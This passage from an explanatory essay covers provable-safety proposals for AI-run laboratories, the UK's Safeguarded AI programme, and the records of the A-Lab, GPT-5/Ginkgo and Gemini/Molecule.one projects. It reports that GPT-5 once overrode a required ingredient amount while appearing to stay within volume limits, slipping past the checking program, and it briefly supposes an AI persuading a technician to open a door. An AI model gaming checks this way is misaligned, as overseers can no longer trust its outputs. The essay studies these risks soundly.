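Dalrymple and colleagues partly agree. They write that perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that people have to learn from observation.

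They reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a system that provably meets its specification for *n* steps will do so in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>. With ε = 0.001, that is 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. In a comment on Dickson's essay, Agustín Martínez Suñe similarly notes that the specification may itself contain probabilities of harm, so the approach doesn't depend on a failure rate of zero. But somebody still has to estimate ε, which is hardest for an experiment nobody has done before.

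Designers can also make a model deliberately pessimistic. Suppose chemists know that the ingredients contain only enough energy to heat the vessel by 30 degrees in total. The designers can then let the modeled reaction release that heat at any time and lower the heater's threshold from 84 degrees to 54. Heating takes the vessel to at most 60 degrees and the reaction adds at most 30, so the vessel stays at or below 90 whenever the reaction releases its heat. The proof now covers many possible reactions, but the lower threshold excludes any recipe that has to start at 80 degrees. The proof also relies on a limit on the quantity of ingredients, which is a budget of the kind described earlier.

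Critics doubt that pessimistic models will be useful for anything complicated. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, calls it "risible" to claim that models can be both sound and informative enough to prove something worthwhile. In the heater example, a model that allowed unlimited heat from the reaction would be sound, but under it no threshold could be proved safe. Another commenter asks how anyone could build a sound model of human psychology.

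Dalrymple and colleagues suggest assuming that people might take any action in a set and checking the specification against each one. This could work when the risk is that a technician opens a door at the wrong moment, but it is much less convincing when the AI system might persuade the technician to open it.

Biology is the hardest case for a laboratory. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that one proposed guarantee would take about "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He adds that about 40% of RNA is unknown and that the proof would also need quantum chemistry. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* names his talk and Dickson's essay as the two most substantive critiques. Both critiques can hold even if proofs are useful in simple settings, as the heater example suggests they are.

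The supporters' other replies are only partly convincing. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an AI system that could carry out complicated, dangerous plans would need accurate predictions, so accurate world models must be possible. This argument applies to deliberate harm but not to laboratory accidents, which can happen through ignorance alone. They also point out that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, and writing down `heaterOff` lets a chemist object to it, but an explicit assumption can still be false.

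Monitoring can catch some false assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that a self-driving car should check while it runs whether its world model still holds, and switch to a simpler backup system if not. For the vessel, a monitor could raise the alarm when the temperature rises with the heater off. Monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee is conditional and the monitor checks the condition. The commenter who called the claims risible likes monitoring but goes too far in saying that a real guarantee would make it pointless. Still, a fast reaction might overheat the vessel before the backup could cool it, so the backup needs its own safety argument.

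A more recent proposal is to learn the world model and measure its error. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) describes agents that would refine a predictive model as they act, build a simpler symbolic version for proofs, and detect and correct deviations from their specifications. It cites earlier work in which researchers learned models with measurable errors, but the combined system is still only a proposal. Error measurements are also most reliable in situations like those the agent has already met, and a search for new materials is meant to go beyond them.

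### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into these ideas through a programme called Safeguarded AI. Its first director was David Dalrymple, lead author of the guaranteed safe AI paper. ARIA originally planned to combine scientific world models and proofs in a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. It was meant to offer the kind of quantitative guarantees that people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

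ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) explained why the agency had stopped an £18 million competition to develop the programme's machine learning part. Dalrymple said that AI had advanced faster than he expected, so many of the necessary capabilities would probably arrive without the programme's help. He also argued that a trusted proof-checking kernel gives AI systems feedback that is much harder to exploit than ordinary tests.

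ARIA then dropped the planned second round of projects on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical processes. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the original purpose was to demonstrate a safer way of deploying AI than open access to general-purpose models, but rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. The first-round projects, including one on supply chains for medicines, were to run to completion.

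In May 2026, Nora Ammann, who had taken over as director and had co-written the guaranteed safe AI paper, published a new plan. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on tools that help AI agents write and check formal proofs, starting with cybersecurity. An earlier US programme showed that formally verified software could withstand sustained attack by testers, even on a crewed helicopter.

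By December 2026, a later version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* was inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, under explicit assumptions about what an attacker can do. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate partner tries to break each system.

The programme has moved towards software, where researchers can still check results exactly and repeat tests freely. The change removes a planned round of demonstrations that might have shown the critics were wrong about physical systems, but it doesn't show that they were right, because ARIA's stated reasons are the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cybersecurity.

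Ammann still lists monitoring and tuning bioreactors, vessels in which living cells make useful products, among possible applications. For scientific models in fields such as epidemiology and climate, her goal is more modest than certified autonomy. Where the evidence is mixed and the causes uncertain, proofs may have to aim to show that a model is consistent rather than correct. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

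## What automated laboratories have shown so far

Researchers in several laboratories have already let software choose real experiments, without the formal guarantees that ARIA hoped for. Their main protection has been to limit the commands the software can send to the machines. The best documented of these laboratories, the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, also provides the clearest example of an evaluator failing on a physical substance.

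### The A-Lab's search for new materials

The A-Lab makes inorganic powders, such as metal oxides, by mixing ingredients and heating them. People chose its target compounds. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, started from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated properties. They kept compounds that the calculations predicted to be stable or nearly stable and that were missing from the main catalogue of known crystal structures. They excluded compounds that contained radioactive, very rare or certain toxic elements, or that were likely to react with air. Of the 146 candidates left, they chose 57 whose ingredients were easy to get.

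For each target, the A-Lab works as follows:

1. A model trained on published recipes finds known materials similar to the target and suggests up to five sets of ingredients. A second model suggests a temperature.
2. Robots weigh and mix the powders, heat them for four hours and grind the product.
3. An instrument scans the product with X-rays, and software estimates how much of each compound it contains.
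4. If the target makes up more than half of the product, the A-Lab has succeeded. Otherwise, an algorithm called ARROWS³ suggests new ingredients or a new temperature.

ARROWS³ is based on the assumption that solids usually react two at a time. It records what each pair produced and avoids intermediate compounds that leave too little energy to drive the last step. For one target containing calcium, iron and phosphorus, this raised the yield by about 70%. It also skips recipes that would only lead to intermediates it has already recorded, much as AlphaProof merges tactics that lead to the same state.

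In 17 days the A-Lab tried 353 recipes, 30% of which produced their targets. By the corrected count, it made 36 of its 57 target compounds. The first recipes, based on the literature, produced 30 of the 36. ARROWS³ improved the yield of nine targets, six of which the first recipes had not produced. People filled the ingredient bottles, cleaned sample holders and dealt with faults. Over a year and a half, the A-Lab's stations had an average fault rate of about 3.9%.

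Experiments in the laboratory also revealed mistakes in the predictions. Every attempt to make one compound of lanthanum, manganese and oxygen instead produced a well-known compound that the calculations had wrongly rated as highly unstable. More simulation of the same kind would have repeated the mistake.

### How the identification failed

The article first appeared as *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, and claimed 41 new compounds from 58 targets. That claim depended on X-ray scans. The regular layers of atoms in a crystal reflect X-rays strongly at particular angles, producing a pattern of peaks that helps identify the crystal. In a method called Rietveld refinement, software calculates the pattern that a proposed structure would produce and adjusts the details until it matches the measurement as closely as possible. Different structures can have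 nearly the same pattern, so even a good match doesn't prove that the proposed structure is correct.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined 43 products, 41 that the A-Lab had reported making by itself and two that its researchers had finished by hand. They concluded that none was new to science. The A-Lab team had classed 36 of the 43 as full successes and the other seven as partial ones. Leeman and colleagues found at least one problem in 35 of the 36.

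| Problem | Products affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| A known disordered form exists, and nothing shows that the atoms took up the predicted order | 24 |
| The calculated pattern fits the measured one very poorly | 18 |
| The structure used in the check is not the one that was predicted | 8 |
| The identification is right, but chemists had already reported the compound | 3 |

The most common problem comes from the Materials Project database, which gives every atom in a crystal a definite position. In real crystals, two metals often share the same positions at random, so a prediction can look like a new compound when it is only an ordered version of a known one.

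Five of the A-Lab's products contained lead, antimony and a third metal. The database predicted that antimony and the third metal would occupy separate sites in the crystal, but chemists had described the same combinations in the 1980s with the two metals mixed at random. In the version with tin, the calculated X-ray patterns of the ordered and disordered forms are almost identical, because X-rays scatter off electrons and a tin atom has 50 to antimony's 51. Fitting the X-ray data therefore could not have shown that the A-Lab had made the new, ordered form.

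For another target, a compound of magnesium, manganese, nickel and oxygen, the scan did show evidence of whether the magnesium and nickel were in the predicted order. If they were, one peak would be 59% as high as the tallest peak, compared with 33% in the known disordered form. The A-Lab's calculated pattern showed this peak much higher than measured, which suggests that the order was absent, but the A-Lab still reported a success.

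Leeman and colleagues think the underlying mistake was looking only for evidence that the target was present. They say a chemist should try to explain the pattern with known compounds, including leftover ingredients, before claiming a new one. They also recommend using a second technique to measure which elements the product contains. In a mixture this gives only an average, so it works best on a nearly pure sample, and they consider the A-Lab's 50% threshold far too low. Their own fits are rough because they had to reconstruct the measurements from published images, and they don't present them as definitive.

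### The authors' reply

The A-Lab team, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, replied in 2026 with an *Author Correction* in *Nature*. They explained that they had intended "novel" to mean new to the A-Lab's software, not necessarily new to science. They also reanalysed the scans by hand, with reviewers checking their work, and confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive. They removed the forty-first compound because the training data had mistakenly included it. The claim of 41 compounds from 58 targets therefore became 36 from 57, and the article's title now says "inorganic materials".

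The two counts of 36 cover different products. The critics include the two that people finished by hand and leave out the partial successes, while Szymanski and colleagues do the opposite. The two groups also asked different questions. Szymanski and colleagues count a disordered version of a target as a success if it has the same composition and basic crystal structure, so a powder can pass their test and still be a compound already known in the 1980s.

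Szymanski and colleagues concede the main point on novelty in their correction, but the two sides still disagree about some of the identifications. Szymanski's group says that in all 36 cases a satisfactory fit is possible only if the target is included, whereas Leeman and colleagues explained several of the patterns with known compounds alone. A review of robotic science, *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), accepts the corrected numbers as evidence that the A-Lab can run a series of experiments by itself and use X-ray scans to guide them.

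Unlike most of the exploits that AlphaEvolve's users found, the A-Lab failure involved little search pressure towards errors in the evaluator, since the first recipes produced 30 of the 36 compounds. The evaluator still accepted the wrong thing because it tested whether a target had formed, and people read the result as a discovery. This resembles a misformalised theorem in Lean, except that a mathematician can reread a theorem, whereas settling what is in a powder may take another sample and another instrument.

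### GPT-5 and the cost of making protein

Language models began running laboratory equipment at about the same time. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built Coscientist around OpenAI's GPT-4 and published it in December 2023. The system searched the web, wrote code for a liquid-handling robot and carried out two well-known types of reaction that join carbon atoms.

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks later ran a much larger project but gave the model less control over the machines. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues asked GPT-5 to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, a way of making proteins without growing living cells. The reaction mixture contains DNA that encodes the protein, a cell extract called lysate that builds it, and many smaller ingredients such as salts, sugars and amino acids.

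People fixed the goal and most of the procedure. In each 20-microlitre reaction, a template filled nine microlitres with standard amounts of lysate, DNA and a base mixture, and GPT-5 chose what went into the other eleven from a list of available ingredients. The template resembled FunSearch's program skeleton, with GPT-5 supplying a recipe instead of a `priority` function. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions for the robots, and a checking program rejected designs that broke the rules or that the robots couldn't carry out.

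The test protein glows green, so an instrument could estimate from the brightness how much of it each reaction had made. Each plate held four copies of each of 78 mixtures, plus reference samples. The results went back to GPT-5, which analysed them and designed the next round.

| Round | Plates | What people changed for this round or just before it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | GPT-5 started with no examples or data; staff adjusted some ingredient solutions to make the results more consistent |
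| 1 | 32 | GPT-5 received the results of round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | Staff added some ingredients that GPT-5 had asked for |
| 3 | 48 | GPT-5 got web access, a computer and a paper describing the previous record; staff improved the lysate and DNA |
| 4 | 62 | No major change |
| 5 | 128 | Designs were chosen with a scoring guide that experts had written |

The six rounds took six months and tested 29,527 different mixtures on 480 plates. Smith and colleagues also report totals of more than 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures for the project. The best mixture produced protein at $422 per gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698. It made 3.04 grams per litre, compared with 2.39.

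GPT-5 was responsible for only part of the saving. Cost per gram is the cost of a litre of mixture divided by the protein it produces. By the published figures, a litre of the old mixture cost $1,676, and a litre of the new one costs about $1,283. Lysate and DNA made up more than 90% of the old cost, and the template used less of both. Lysate fell from 30% of the volume to 25%, and DNA from 8.7 units of concentration to 5. These reductions explain most of the drop in cost per litre. GPT-5 still had to find mixtures that made more protein with these smaller amounts, and it cut the cost of the other ingredients from $60 to $26 per gram. Staff also helped raise the yield by improving the lysate and DNA.

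Performance jumped in round 3, but so much changed at once that nobody can tell which change mattered most. Before GPT-5 was given the paper on the previous record, it had already suggested several of the ingredients used in that paper, which is some evidence that the model supplied useful ideas of its own.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The researchers took the old record from another laboratory's paper instead of running both mixtures side by side. The three cheapest mixtures cost $422, $425 and $430 per gram, but measured yields varied by up to about 10% between copies of the same mixture, so their order may be due to chance.

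The search also optimised a proxy, because GPT-5's mixtures were compared on plates, where reactions get little oxygen, but the headline cost comes from larger tubes that people tested by hand. Among the six best mixtures, the $422 one had the lowest yield on plates, and the one with the highest ranked fifth in tubes. Smith and colleagues retested selected mixtures in tubes for this reason. They also tried one mixture on twelve other proteins, and only six were visible in a standard test.

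In one design, GPT-5 broke the rules by trying to override the required amount of base mixture so that it could add more of other ingredients while appearing to stay within 20 microlitres. The checking program missed this, and the robots put more liquid in the wells than intended. The researchers then corrected the program. In a later design, GPT-5 made a unit conversion error, so every reaction on the plate contained only glucose and ribose as added ingredients and made no protein. The researchers found no other flawed designs among the 480 plates.

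### A reaction the system proposed

Google and Molecule.one gave their system the broader task of exploring promising ingredients for a new chemical reaction. According to UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, they combined Google's Gemini 4 Argon with Molecule.one's chemistry platform, Maria. People also asked for every step of the reaction to take place in a single container, to keep costs down.

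Within three days the system proposed removing a nitrogen atom from a molecule and joining two common building blocks with a carbon-carbon bond. Maria worked out conditions for 384 experiments, chemists adjusted the plan, and robots carried it out.

Almost all of the experiments in the first series failed. Chemists found that two ingredients used in nearly every one were incompatible, which neither they nor the AI had predicted. An experiment proposed by the AI left out one of the two ingredients, and it worked. People and the AI then designed a second series without that ingredient, and 37 of 96 attempts succeeded. In a final round, six of seven single-container reactions worked. The team reported that the reaction worked with a wide range of starting compounds. It also reported that the AI had misread some of the papers it cited.

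The system planned 384 experiments together, so it repeated the same mistake hundreds of times before anyone could learn from it. A search that tested one candidate at a time would have hit the incompatibility early and changed course. Running a few of the mixtures first would probably also have exposed the problem, with far fewer wasted experiments.

Other automated laboratories have concentrated on tuning a known process. Rainbow, a system with four robotic modules, made 3,648 batches of perovskite nanocrystals, tiny crystals that emit light. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* reports that Rainbow optimised the efficiency and colour purity of their glow at six target colours, then scaled up the synthesis thirtyfold.

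Google DeepMind, the company behind AlphaEvolve, announced plans for an automated materials laboratory in the UK in 2026 (Google DeepMind, 2025). The laboratory would be built around Gemini and would make and measure hundreds of materials a day, with a team of researchers overseeing the work. In February 2026 the UK's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, said that it would open that year, according to Swissinfo's *Google DeepMind abrirá en Reino Unido su primer laboratorio de IA totalmente*. Google DeepMind has not announced any results from it so far.

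If the laboratory works at 200 materials a day, people will struggle to check its identifications. The A-Lab tried about 21 recipes a day, and after two years of argument its team still considered four of its 40 reported successes inconclusive. The same proportion of 200 materials would be about 20 doubtful cases a day.

### How closed the action spaces were

Only the A-Lab, the GPT-5 project and the Molecule.one project have published enough detail to compare what the software could choose.

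| System | What the software could choose | What people fixed | How closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Lab | Ingredients and temperature for each target | Targets, available ingredients, equipment and heating time | Closed |
| GPT-5 and Ginkgo | Amounts of listed ingredients; from round 3, also what to read online and what analysis code to run | Protein, ingredient list, amounts of lysate and DNA, all robot instructions | Closed for the laboratory, open for software |
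| Gemini and Maria | The reaction itself, its ingredients and its conditions | The general task, the equipment and, after revision, the final plan | Partly open, with chemists reviewing the plan |

The results in the table count against a simple link between freedom and success. GPT-5 improved after it got the web and a computer, but its physical options stayed almost the same. Gemini and Maria had the most chemical freedom and also the most expensive failure, though they attempted something harder than adjusting a recipe.

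Those of these laboratories with closed action spaces are limited only by a fixed list of physical steps, which people can extend quite easily. The A-Lab's control software accepts jobs from researchers or other programs, so its owners could connect a general agent without changing the robots.

### What a record without accidents can show

The published accounts describe faults, failed reactions and mistaken identifications, but no fire, injury or leak. Even if that record is complete, it doesn't show that the risk is low. If an event has never happened in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still be about 3/*n*, because that rate gives a 5% chance of seeing no cases.

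| Project | Experiments | Accident rate still compatible with no accidents |
|---|---|---|
| A-Lab | 353 recipes | About 1 in 120 |
| Rainbow | 3,648 syntheses | About 1 in 1,200 |
| GPT-5 and Ginkgo | About 36,000 mixtures | About 1 in 12,000 |

At a rate of 1 in 1,200, a laboratory that ran 300 experiments a day would have an accident every four days on average.

The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that future experiments will resemble past ones. GPT-5's 36,000 mixtures combined tiny amounts of much the same ingredients, so running more of them would reveal almost nothing about a laboratory where an agent could order any chemical and write its own procedures. These projects were probably uneventful mainly because they used approved equipment and short ingredient lists. This supports such limits, but nobody ran the same work without them for comparison.

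The A-Lab's researchers excluded mercury and arsenic as toxic but allowed lead, and the laboratory went on to make several lead compounds. They may well have judged that the machines could handle lead safely. But a program that relied only on their list of toxic elements to define "toxic" would have treated lead as harmless.

A different hazard is that people might misuse the results. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that a model able to improve laboratory protocols may have implications for biosecurity, which the company says it assesses and tries to reduce. Limits on the robots do little to prevent misuse, because someone could use an improved protocol in a laboratory without such limits.

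Small errors may be more informative than the absence of accidents. In the GPT-5 project, 2 of 480 plates had serious design flaws. The checking program had passed both, and people found the flaws only after the robots had run the experiments. Because the ingredients were harmless, the flaws wasted only two plates. In the Molecule.one project, the unforeseen clash between two ingredients stopped a reaction from working, but chemicals that react unexpectedly can also release heat or gas.
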